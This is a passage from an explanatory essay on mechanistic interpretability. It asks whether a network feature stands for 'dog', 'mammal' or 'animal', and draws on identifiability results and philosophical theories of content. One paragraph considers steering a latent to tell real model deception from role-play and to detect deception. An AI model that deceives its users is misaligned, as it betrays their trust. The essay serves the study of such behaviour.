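| Estimation error | Another sample of pictures would favour "mammal" over "dog" by chance |
| Misspecification | None of the candidate labels fits the feature well |
| Non-identifiability | "Dog", "mammal" and "animal" fit equally well because every animal in the data is a dog |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher measures which inputs activate the feature and reports what the feature does |

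*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and gives two causes. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, and the paper suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, as when the "dog" and "pet" latents both raise "eats". The suggested remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions, such as removing both latents together.

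The same work defines an explanation's error as its average error over a chosen set of questions about the network. If some explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions can't reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones correctly. A researcher who already asks only about dogs therefore can't make the label more certain by dropping more questions.

The analyst's choices can also change the conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuit discovery in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must predict which of two people a sentence will name next. He varied seven choices, such as how to remove components and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file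 under the EU's AI Act, describing roughly where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components are involved.

Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) located the behaviour in early layers, while the next most common (28%) located it in late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. At equal sizes, real circuits were more consistent than random ones, so the method's results are not just chance. This is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task, and its statements concern layers instead of concepts. But an intervention on a latent involves similar choices, including the clamping strength, the prompts and the words to measure. If the intervention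 favours "animal" only at one clamping strength, the label should include that strength.

### Replies to the identifiability results

One reply is to accept several explanations, which Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control a network. They cite a dispute about interventions that may activate pathways that are normally dormant. Makelov and others argued that explanations based on such interventions can misrepresent the mechanism, while Wu and others replied that people can still use them to predict and change the model's behaviour. For a camera that will never leave the dog kennel, "dog" and "mammal" are equally good explanations for these purposes.

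A unique explanation requires stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect on the behaviour. They also recommend checking an explanation against many criteria at once, as neuroscientists do. They doubt that simplicity will be enough to pick out one explanation, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more component. Simplicity is no more useful for choosing among "dog", "mammal" and "animal", since each is a single variable with two values.

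Another proposal is to restrict the maps between the network and the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for these maps could allow too many claims about what a system represents. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a sufficiently flexible map can achieve a high interchange accuracy even when the network doesn't implement the hypothesis. For example, a complicated map could itself recognise animals from a layer's raw activations, which would make the network seem to have a variable for "animal". The map that combines the dog, cat and lizard latents calculates much less, but it still adds a step that the network might not perform. A rule must therefore specify how much a map may calculate, and a stricter rule will favour narrower labels in this case.

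Restricting the candidates to a shortlist has a similar drawback, since the best label may not be on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report such a shortlist as an assumption. It also argues that even if each network implements one true algorithm, as some believe, the evidence still has to single that algorithm out.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that large language models may behave differently, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. The problem may also be permanent, and they compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

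### When interventions break a tie

An intervention can distinguish two nested labels if they predict different results and the researcher can recognise the result without assuming either label. Suppose an image classifier can output "dog", "cat", "lizard" or "no animal", and the only available pictures of animals show dogs. Raising a feature on a picture of an empty room might make all three animal outputs more likely, which fits the label "animal", or only "dog", which fits the label "dog". The available pictures alone couldn't have shown this difference. The intervention shows only the feature's effects. Even if raising the feature makes all three animal outputs more likely, a picture of a cat might not activate it.

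If the classifier can answer only "animal" or "no animal", the same experiment can't show which concept the feature stands for. Raising the feature makes "animal" more likely whether the feature stands for dogs, mammals or all animals. The result is also ambiguous if the researcher measures the effect on a later feature instead of the final answer. The later feature needs a label too, and if that label comes from the same pictures of dogs, "dog" and "animal" will fit it equally well. Measuring the final answer avoids this problem, but only if the possible answers distinguish the concepts.

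A steering experiment could test whether a latent stands for "deception" or "fiction about deception". A researcher might increase the latent's activation while a language model answers a customer's question about a product. If the reply turns into a story about a swindler, that favours "fiction about deception". If the model makes a false claim about the product, the result is less clear, because Smith and colleagues found it hard to tell real deception from role-play. Even a clear result would show only what happens when the latent is artificially increased. To use the latent to detect deception, researchers would also need to know whether it activates when the model deceives someone without any intervention.

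## Theories on which something fixes the concept

Activations and interventions are evidence about what a feature stands for, but they don't define it. If a latent is active only on dogs but has effects that fit any animal, a researcher who wants a single label has to know which of these facts matters more. A theory of content explains what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, what a state stands for might depend on its relation to inputs, its effects on behaviour, the training examples, or its relations to other states. Philosophers developed most theories of content for animals and people. If one of these theories is correct and singles out one concept, the choice between "dog" and "animal" may be underdetermined by the evidence but not indeterminate.

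### The most specific information

Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information, which in his view exists in the world whether or not anybody interprets it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it with probabilities. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

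A signal that makes it certain that a picture shows a dog also makes it certain that it shows a mammal and an animal. Dretske describes the wider information as nested in the narrower. In his example, a signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Information alone therefore cannot determine whether the right label for the first signal is "dog", "mammal" or "animal".

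Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, singles out one piece of the information a signal carries by distinguishing two ways of carrying it. A signal carries a fact about an object in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about that object, and in analog form if it also carries something more specific. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what colour the cup is. Each signal carries only one piece of information about an object in digital form, the most specific one. For a feature that is active on the 100 dogs and nothing else, that piece is "dog".

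Dretske thinks classification begins when a system discards information. He imagines a car whose speed can take 100 equally likely values, from 0 to 99 miles per hour. The speedometer registers the exact value, which is log₂ 100 or about 6.6 bits of information. A second device converts the reading into one of four tones, which indicate the gear a novice driver should use. The third tone sounds between 25 and 49 miles per hour, so it carries only log₂(100/25) = 2 bits and does not distinguish 32 from 43 miles per hour. Learning a concept similarly changes which information gets through. A child looking at a daffodil already receives everything she needs to recognise it as one, but may extract only the information that it is a flower.

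A feature's exact value is more like the speedometer than the tone. If a value of 7.9314 occurs for only one photograph, the most specific information it carries is that the picture shows a black poodle on a red rug, which is far narrower than "dog". To get back to "dog", a researcher has to ignore differences between high values, and the choice of threshold can change the label. Dretske's example suggests letting the system set the threshold. If the later layers respond in the same way to every value above 5, those values together correspond to one tone.

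Newer work also tends towards narrow concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say the Golden Gate Bridge latent stands for that bridge, rather than for "bridge" or "famous landmark", because only the Golden Gate Bridge produces its strongest activations. By that test, the earlier feature with the values 8, 3 and 1 stands for "dog", although it is active on every animal. Beckmann and Queloz don't regard the test as sufficient, and also consider whether the feature has a causal role that explains the model's success.

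### The demand for certainty

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 has the opposite effect on a feature with false positives, widening its content. Suppose a feature is active only on 95 of the 100 pictures of dogs and on 5 pictures of cats. Given that it is active, the probability of a dog is 0.95, so it doesn't carry the information that the picture shows a dog. It does carry the information that the picture shows a mammal and, more specifically, a dog or cat.

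Dretske gives three reasons for not accepting a probability below 1. With a limit of 0.9, a signal could carry "dog" and "indoors" at 0.91 each but not "dog indoors", which might have a probability of only 0.83. Information could also disappear along a chain of accurate copies. If each of 20 layers independently preserved a fact with a probability of 0.99, the chance that it reached the last layer would be only 0.82. Finally, any limit below 1 would be arbitrary. Somebody who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know it is red before looking.

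Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, objected that some errors persist despite every effort to eliminate them, and that scientists have treated such errors as irreducibly probabilistic since the eighteenth century. If he is right, almost no real signal meets Dretske's standard. Dretske answers that information always presupposes a stable background, which he calls the channel conditions. For example, engineers don't count the possibility that a voltmeter's spring might one day behave like putty as noise. But he accepts that choosing what to treat as stable is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. In the example, treating cats as an irrelevant possibility raises the probability of "dog" to 1, so whoever sets the channel conditions also helps to choose the label.

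The theory works better for concepts that coincide by accident, because Dretske requires a lawful connection between the signal and the fact. If all spheres happened to be plastic, a state could carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. In the dog kennel, every mammal is a dog only because the owner admits no other mammals. If a cat would activate the feature, the feature depends on the presence of a mammal, so it carries "mammal" but not "dog", even though no recording from the kennel could show this. Someone could still defend "dog" by calling the ban on cats a channel condition.

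### Choosing the strongest dependence

Around 2000, Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith separately proposed statistical theories that need no certainty. Roughly, a state stands for whatever it depends on most strongly. A common measure of dependence is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(F; C) = Σ P(f, c) · log₂[P(f, c) / (P(f)·P(c))]

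Here f is whether the feature is active, c is whether the concept is present, and the sum covers all four combinations.

For the feature that is active on exactly the 100 dogs among 1,000 images, the initial uncertainty about its activity is 0.47 bits. Knowing which pictures show dogs removes all of this uncertainty, but the mammal label removes only part of it. The feature is inactive on all 700 pictures without mammals, but it is active on a third of the 300 with mammals, so 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain for those. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.92, or 0.28 bits, so the mutual information between the feature and the mammal label is 0.19 bits. The table gives the result for each label and for some other features.

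| Feature active on | dog | mammal | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 100 dogs | **0.47** | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 95 dogs and 5 cats | **0.40** | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| all 300 mammals | 0.19 | **0.88** | 0.28 |
| the 100 dogs, with no other animals in the set | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The five cats no longer widen the feature's content, so they can count as errors. The measure doesn't always yield the narrowest concept, since it gives "mammal" for a feature active on all mammals. When the only animals are dogs, it doesn't single out one of the nested concepts.

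Which concept shares the most information with a feature also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a feature is active on all the dogs and half of the other mammals. In the full set, "mammal" shares 0.45 bits with the feature and "dog" shares 0.27. Among the 300 mammals alone, "dog" shares 0.25 bits and "mammal" shares none, because every picture shows a mammal. Eliasmith's theory avoids relying on one researcher's probe set by comparing dependence across all stimulus conditions, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each condition.

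A harder problem is that the activation set always scores highest if it is a candidate. For the feature active on 95 dogs and 5 cats, the concept "one of these 95 dogs or 5 cats" shares 0.47 bits of information with the feature, more than "dog" does. Under that label, none of the feature's responses count as errors. A defender can exclude such concepts by admitting only kinds that exist independently of the feature, such as species. But "dog", "mammal" and "animal" all qualify, and the choice of other kinds to admit can change which concept scores highest, as it did for fit scores.

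Some philosophers doubt that dependence amounts to representation. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, points out that a state can have high mutual information with something in the environment without representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. Wu is interested in states that a system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. The 0.47 bits for "dog" don't show that the model uses the feature in this way, or that the feature can be wrong by the model's own standards.

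### The disjunction problem

In 1987 Jerry Fodor argued that causes alone can't fix content, because they leave no room for error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies his argument to machine learning. Suppose a state that normally occurs when somebody sees a dog also occurs when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", so the horse hasn't caused a mistake. Nested concepts make this disjunction problem easier to miss, because the wider concept has an ordinary name. When a cat activates a feature, the activation is an error if the feature is labeled "dog" but correct if it is labeled "mammal".

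One answer is to count only causes that operate under ideal conditions, such as good light. These conditions are difficult to specify without already assuming a label for the feature. For example, pictures of cats are ideal for testing a mammal feature but misleading for testing a dog feature.

Fodor's own answer is asymmetric dependence. Horses in poor light activate the state only because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped activating it, these horses would stop activating it too, but if the horses stopped, dogs would still activate it. The connection with horses depends on the connection with dogs and not the reverse, so the state means "dog".

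A researcher could try a version of this on a network by retraining a feature to ignore dogs and then testing it on cats. If the feature detects a property that all mammals share, removing its response to that property should stop it responding to both dogs and cats, while adding a narrow exception for dogs should leave its response to cats intact. That difference would favour "mammal". But both changes stop dogs from activating the feature, so the theory needs to specify which one counts as breaking the connection with dogs.

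Critics also argue that Fodor has the explanation backwards, since the horse's effect may depend on the dog's only because the state already means "dog". Fodor replied that he was offering a sufficient condition for content and didn't have to explain why the dependence holds. Philosophers still disagree about how much he achieved. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher describes talking with three people connected to Rutgers, Fodor's university, who considered it accepted there that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought that Fodor, Dretske and others had made important progress.

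Landau and Keren use the problem against a prominent claim about AI, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its supporters measure how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are within a model, and find that different models' measurements agree more as models improve. They infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality. But two networks could both place all dogs close together and far from empty rooms, and this would not settle whether either network represents dogs or animals. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and others that chance correlations become more common as models grow. When Gröger and others corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared, though some local ones remained.

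### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics explains error through function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts were selected for doing so. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something even when it fails to indicate it.

Feser (2010) discusses Dretske's later example of bacteria that use internal magnets to find water without oxygen. A bar magnet can steer them the wrong way. On this theory, the internal magnets' state still means that oxygen-free water lies that way, because its function is to lead the bacteria to such water. Dretske worried that the function is indeterminate. It could equally be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case the bar magnet causes no error. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts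 of the failure suggest how to build a better theory.

The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves, including lead pellets.

| The frog snaps at | If its state means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an edible beetle | error | correct | correct |
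| a lead pellet | error | error | correct |

If almost every small dark moving thing in the frog's evolutionary past was a fly, then frogs that snapped at flies, frogs that snapped at food and frogs that snapped at small dark things left about the same number of descendants, so all three contents fit the history equally well. "Fly" is nested within "frog food" much as "dog" is nested within "animal".

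The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as on what survives. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because colour has no effect on whether a ball falls through. Similarly, snapping at flies helped frogs because flies are nutritious, not because they are dark.

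In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses this argument, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, to rule out "small black flying thing". He describes the remaining property as being a fly or being nutritious, so he doesn't decide between those two nested concepts. The proportionality principle from the example of the pigeon and the scarlet target would favour "nutritious", because an edible beetle would have helped the frog just as much.

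Ruth Millikan reaches a similar answer by looking at the signal's consumer, which is the part of the system, or the other animal, that uses the signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response helps them survive. A frog's digestive system benefits only if the tongue brings back food, so for Millikan the frog's signal represents "frog food".

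Karen Neander looks at the producer instead. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and evolution selected it for doing so because this led to food. She concludes that the frog represents a "small dark moving thing". On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly and has only eaten the wrong thing, which many people find odd. Neander replied that this matches how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision. She objects to Millikan's view because the frog is unlikely to represent everything that success requires, such as the fly not being poisonous or sitting beside a snake. Millikan can reply that these are background conditions, but she then needs a way to separate them from the content.

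Neander and Millikan disagree about the latent that is active only on dogs but makes words that apply to any animal more likely. If training selected the latent for that effect, Neander's approach favours "dog" and Millikan's favours "animal".

Millikan's approach also allows a state to be wrong most of the time. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* mentions Millikan's example of very cautious warning signals. An animal that signals danger at every rustle will usually be wrong, but the signal can still mean danger if the few correct alarms explain why it survived. A latent could therefore stand for deception even if most of the passages that activate it contain none, though no score based on correlation would show this.

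### Training as selection

A network has no ancestors, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that its training is a form of selection, which gives its internal states functions and makes it possible for the network to apply them incorrectly. On this view, the loss plays the role that survival plays for the frog.

The loss is an average over the training examples:

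L = (1/n) · Σᵢ error(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the network's output for example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. Suppose a network learns from the kennel's pictures to report whether an animal is present, and every animal is a dog. A version that detects dogs and a version that detects all animals give the same output on every training picture. Each term in the sum is the same for both, so the loss can't favour either.

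Training still ends with one set of weights, and the feature may or may not respond to cats. The starting weights, the network's design and any penalty on large weights can all influence whether it does. But if those factors decide it, training didn't keep the response because it detected dogs rather than animals. On Neander's approach, the best description might be the combination of fur, muzzle and ears that changed the weights, which needn't match "dog" or "animal".

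The source of the answers treated as correct in training may also determine which concept a feature stands for. Williams distinguishes pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token, from later training on human ratings. Pretraining rewards a true continuation only when it is also the one in the text. Human raters can reward an answer because it is true, so truth becomes one of the causes of what the model learns. Williams concludes that training on ratings can give a model the task of producing true answers, while pretraining gives it only the task of producing probable ones.

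The same reasoning could separate "dog" from "animal" even when dogs are the only animals in the training pictures. Suppose two kennels have identical sets of such pictures. One owner asks a worker to mark every picture that shows a dog, and the other asks a worker to mark every picture that shows an animal. The workers produce identical files, and networks trained on them from the same starting weights become identical too. But the first worker would have left a picture of a cat unmarked, while the second would have marked it. If content depends on what the marks depended on, the feature stands for "dog" in the first network and "animal" in the second.

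One objection is that this difference doesn't affect anything the networks do. Both will respond to their first cat in the same way, so knowing the content wouldn't help a researcher predict the response. A defender of teleosemantics can answer that content determines what counts as a mistake, so if both networks respond to the cat, only the first has made a mistake.

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises the same issue. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no history, so under classical teleosemantics its thoughts have no content. According to Landau and Keren, Shea replies that the copy lacks settled content at first but acquires it as it learns from success and failure. By the same reasoning, a file of random weights that happened to match a trained model's would have no content until further training gave its states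 a function.

In language models, the training text usually separates the concepts, since different words follow "dog" and "animal". But Williams notes that a model trained only on text might represent the statistics of words and not the things they refer to, so a feature might stand for the word "dog" rather than for dogs or animals.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent poses a further problem because the SAE's training selected it, not the model's. When the latent for "starts with S" did not activate on "short", it failed to detect the letter but served the SAE's objective. Whether this counts as misrepresentation depends on which training history gives the latent its function.

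### Examples that anchor a concept

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network for what determines its content. They imagine a system called SmartCredit, which gives a customer a credit score of 550, and the customer asks why that number means anything about her credit. The programmers trained the system on millions of old cases to match scores that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program could have learned to estimate political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory that a word refers to something because of a causal history that began with examples of it. On this view, SmartCredit's output can mean "high risk" because of how training connected it to earlier cases.

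For nested concepts, this faces an old objection to Kripke's theory. Someone who introduces a word by pointing at a dog also points at a mammal and an animal, so the examples don't determine which kind the word names. A natural reply is that the speaker's intention determines it. For an output neuron, the intention of the people who labelled the data could play that role, as in the two kennels. A hidden neuron has no labellers. When Lucie asks what a number in the middle of SmartCredit means, the bank replies that the number means nothing by itself.

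### Three criteria for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding turned several of these ideas into tests. She proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. A researcher can check the first condition with a probe, and the second by removing the information and seeing whether the system performs worse.

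The labels "dog", "mammal" and "animal" can all pass for the feature that is active on exactly the 100 dogs. The feature carries information about all three categories. Suppose other features detect the remaining animals. Removing the dog feature then makes the network miss the 100 dog pictures, whether its task is to find the dogs or all 600 animals. If a toy dog activates the feature, the feature misrepresents the toy as a dog, a mammal or an animal, depending on the label.

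Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection fails to distinguish the supposed content from confounding ones. This method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no new probe succeeds. For example, it can't separate the nested concepts "dog" and "animal" if every animal in the data is a dog, because the probes for both have identical training labels, so removing one property removes the other.

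Harding's criteria still reject many labels, and she intended them for testing hypotheses that a researcher already has. Williams disagrees with her mainly about the task, which she is willing to stipulate but he thinks the training history should determine. A response to a cat counts as a failure if the stipulated task is "find the dogs" and as a success if it is "find the animals", so stipulating the task can decide the question that the test was supposed to answer.

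### Structure in place of correlation

Structural theories start with relations between states, whereas the theories so far assign content to one state at a time. A set of states corresponds to a set of things if there is a way to match them so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For example, cells in a rat's brain that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their connections work like a map. Williams describes a similar match in language models such as BERT, where terms for similar colours produce similar activations.

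Such matches are easy to find. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the relations between the things represented. As possible evidence of sensitivity, he cites an experiment by Merullo and others on questions about capital cities. A vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" when they added it in another context, though adding it had no effect in 37% of cases.

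A network could preserve the nesting of concepts. The region of activation space for dogs might lie inside the region for mammals, and that inside the region for animals. Williams mentions relations of this kind but considers it an open question whether language models are sensitive to them. Even if they are, the nesting alone wouldn't determine which concept each region stands for. Golden retriever, dog, mammal, vertebrate and animal are each nested inside the next, and there are ten ways to match three of them to the three regions while preserving the nesting. Further relations would narrow the choice. For example, if the middle region also contains cats and excludes lizards, "dog" and "vertebrate" are no longer good names for it.

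Williams proposes choosing between two structures that a network might exploit by adjusting its activations to match each in turn more closely and comparing the effects on performance. Chen and others (2023) tried this with one structure, the locations of cities. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that they tested no rival structure, such as how often words occur together. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

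His test requires the two structures to differ somewhere. Real capitals differ from common word pairs, for example, because people often mention Australia with Sydney, which isn't its capital. In a model whose only animals are dogs, the structures for "dog" and "animal" may not differ, in which case any adjustment that improves the match with one will improve the match with the other equally.

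## Views on which the choice belongs partly to the interpreter

Theories of content are meant to explain what makes one label correct, but many of them provide no such explanation when a network was trained on no animals except dogs. Perhaps no single label is correct. People have reached this conclusion for very different reasons, not all of which apply to nested concepts.

### "Gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life). Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing can't show which one the word means.

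The linguist could point first at the ears and then at the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but only by knowing which expression means "is the same as". If the linguist translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker's "yes" also fits "rabbit part". Quine concluded that no fact settles which translation is correct, so the problem is indeterminacy and not just a lack of evidence.

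Quine didn't extend this conclusion to "rabbit" and "animal". The linguist can tell these apart by showing the speaker other animals and asking "gavagai?" each time, as a researcher can test a dog feature on a cat.

Quine later gave a more general argument, which uses a rule φ that pairs each thing with exactly one other thing, its proxy. For example, φ could pair each object with the rest of the universe. We can then reinterpret the whole language so that a name for x refers to φ(x), and a predicate F applies to φ(x) exactly when F originally applied to x. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although the words now refer to different things. A researcher could reinterpret an entire dictionary of features in the same way without changing any predictions.

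A proxy rule φ can't turn "dog" into "animal". Because φ is one-to-one, it preserves the number of things a concept covers, and in the running example "dog" covers 100 images while "animal" covers 600.

### What access to the weights adds

Quine's linguist can observe only behaviour, while a researcher can record every activation in a network and change any of them. This access makes nested labels easier to test, but it doesn't refute Quine, who held that even all the physical facts would not determine a single correct translation.

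The way a network combines features provides more facts that an interpretation has to fit. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way speakers combine words can favour one translation. For example, a brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part but is not a white rabbit. If a network combines a "gavagai" feature with a "white" feature, a researcher could test whether the combination is active on this rabbit. If it isn't, "rabbit" is the simpler interpretation. A follower of Quine could still keep "rabbit part" by reinterpreting the combination as "part of a white rabbit".

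Some networks may represent both the whole and its parts. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses a rabbit feature in vision models that has several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. This structure would let later layers treat an ear differently from a rabbit, but Balsam's account is not a test of Quine's alternatives.

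Other parts of the argument have no counterpart in a simple image classifier, because it has no expression for "the same". Quine also distinguished "gavagai" as a reaction to a whole scene from "gavagai" as a term for particular objects. A feature that has one value per picture is more like the reaction to a whole scene. It may register that there is a rabbit in the scene without representing where one rabbit ends and the next begins. In that case, the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts might not arise, but the choice between "rabbit" and "animal" still would.

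### The qua problem

Someone who points at a dog is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. This earlier objection to Kripke's theory is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", and Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss it in *Language and Reality* (1987). The causal link to the example is the same whichever kind the word names, so it can't explain why the word names one kind rather than another.

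Devitt and Sterelny answer that the speaker must also think of the example under some description, such as "animal of this species". This makes the theory partly causal and partly descriptive. It also moves the problem to the description, whose words or thoughts need an explanation of their own reference.

Devitt also emphasised that people introduce a word many times, using different examples. Training a classifier is similar, since each labelled picture links the output to another example. If the pictures include cats and lizards marked "not a dog", the examples rule out "mammal" and "animal". In the dog kennel, every example is a dog, so repetition doesn't rule out the broader concepts.

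Appealing to a description doesn't help with hidden neurons, because nobody labels them. Reading the weights can show how a neuron responds to other inputs and affects later layers, but it reveals nothing more about whether the neuron represents a dog "as a dog" or "as an animal".

A researcher could avoid the qua problem by letting the feature stand for exactly the inputs that activate it. "Dog" would then be too narrow if a cat also activated the feature. But no activation could then be a mistake, which is Fodor's disjunction problem. To allow for mistakes, the researcher needs some other fact to make "dog" correct, which raises the qua problem again.

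### Naturalness as a tie-breaker

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that the world helps to fix what words refer to. He called a property natural to the extent that it marks a real similarity between things rather than grouping them arbitrarily. When several interpretations fit the use of a word equally well, he thought the correct one assigns it the most natural property.

This would favour "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part", and "dog" over "dog if first seen before Monday, otherwise cat". It would also exclude "one of these 95 dogs or 5 cats", a concept whose only merit is that it fits a feature's recordings perfectly.

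Naturalness is less useful for choosing among nested concepts. Lewis suggested that the longer a property's definition in terms of the most basic physical properties, the less natural the property is. Nobody can write out such a definition for "dog" or "animal", so nobody can compare the lengths of the two definitions. Biology doesn't provide a ranking by naturalness either, since dogs, mammals and animals are all groups with a common ancestry.

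Everyday concepts also may not match natural divisions. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes natural kinds as concepts that exist in the world independently of human goals. The chemical elements are a supposed example. Quine thought people have an innate ability to judge similarity and find such kinds. Freiesleben points out that if networks develop the same concepts as people, that would suggest people also acquired them by solving prediction problems. But he leaves open the possibility that human concepts are only social conventions, in which case a researcher who ranks English labels would learn about English speakers.

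A realist could measure naturalness relative to the network instead. Suppose a network has features for fur and for nursing young, and its later layers use both together. "Mammal" would then have a short definition in terms of the network's features, while "dog" might need a long one. This ranking wouldn't depend on the researcher's preferences, but it assumes that the other features have the right labels.

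### The best explanation for a particular interpreter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with and partly on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who only wants to steer a model crudely may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

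They also think that whether an explanation is true to the network doesn't depend on who reads it. A trained network contains what they call an ur-explanation, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures. An explanation E is faithful to a model over a set of data D to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations on D, so predicting the final output correctly isn't enough.

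These claims are compatible if faithfulness limits which explanations are acceptable and the interpreter chooses among those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to describe observations more briefly. A calculation shows how this could work for nested labels. Take the earlier feature that is active on 95 dogs and 5 cats. An interpreter wants to record which of the 1,000 images activate it, by giving a label and then listing the exceptions. Choosing one label from about 1,000 takes 10 bits. (The table leaves out the few bits needed to state the number of exceptions.)

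| Label | Bits for the label | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 68 | **78** |
| mammal | 10 | 271 | 281 |
| animal | 10 | 385 | 395 |
| no label | 0 | 464 | 464 |

A label is worse the more exceptions it needs, which depends on the network, and the harder it is to express, which depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. "Dog" is the best label for an interpreter who has the word, while "mammal" is the best available label for one who doesn't.

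If the only animals in the dataset D are dogs and the feature is active on all of them, the three labels predict the same activations on D without exceptions, so they are equally faithful. The choice then depends on how readily the interpreter uses each word, and a person who uses "dog" most often would choose "dog". A different dataset that includes cats could distinguish the labels, but someone has to choose the dataset.

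The interpreter also has to choose what counts as a close match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry's Koan, the principle that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and extend it to how precision is measured. The earlier feature with the values 8, 3 and 1 shows why the measure matters. We can use each label to predict one value for the images it covers and another for the rest, choosing the two values that give the best result.

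| Label | Total squared error | Images wrong by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | **1,200** | 200 |
| mammal | 1,838 | **100** |
| animal | 3,683 | 300 |

The first measure favours "dog" because large errors on the dogs would count heavily, while the second favours "mammal" because it ignores the size of errors. Once somebody has chosen the measure, the data and the candidate labels, the result no longer depends on anyone's opinion. A realist can accept this and ask researchers to state all three choices.

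Extraction methods also contain assumptions of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an SAE means assuming that features are sparse and linear, and that choosing a TopK design means assuming that weak activations are rarely important. A researcher who thinks the data alone produced the label "dog" may have overlooked these assumptions.

### Concepts without a human name

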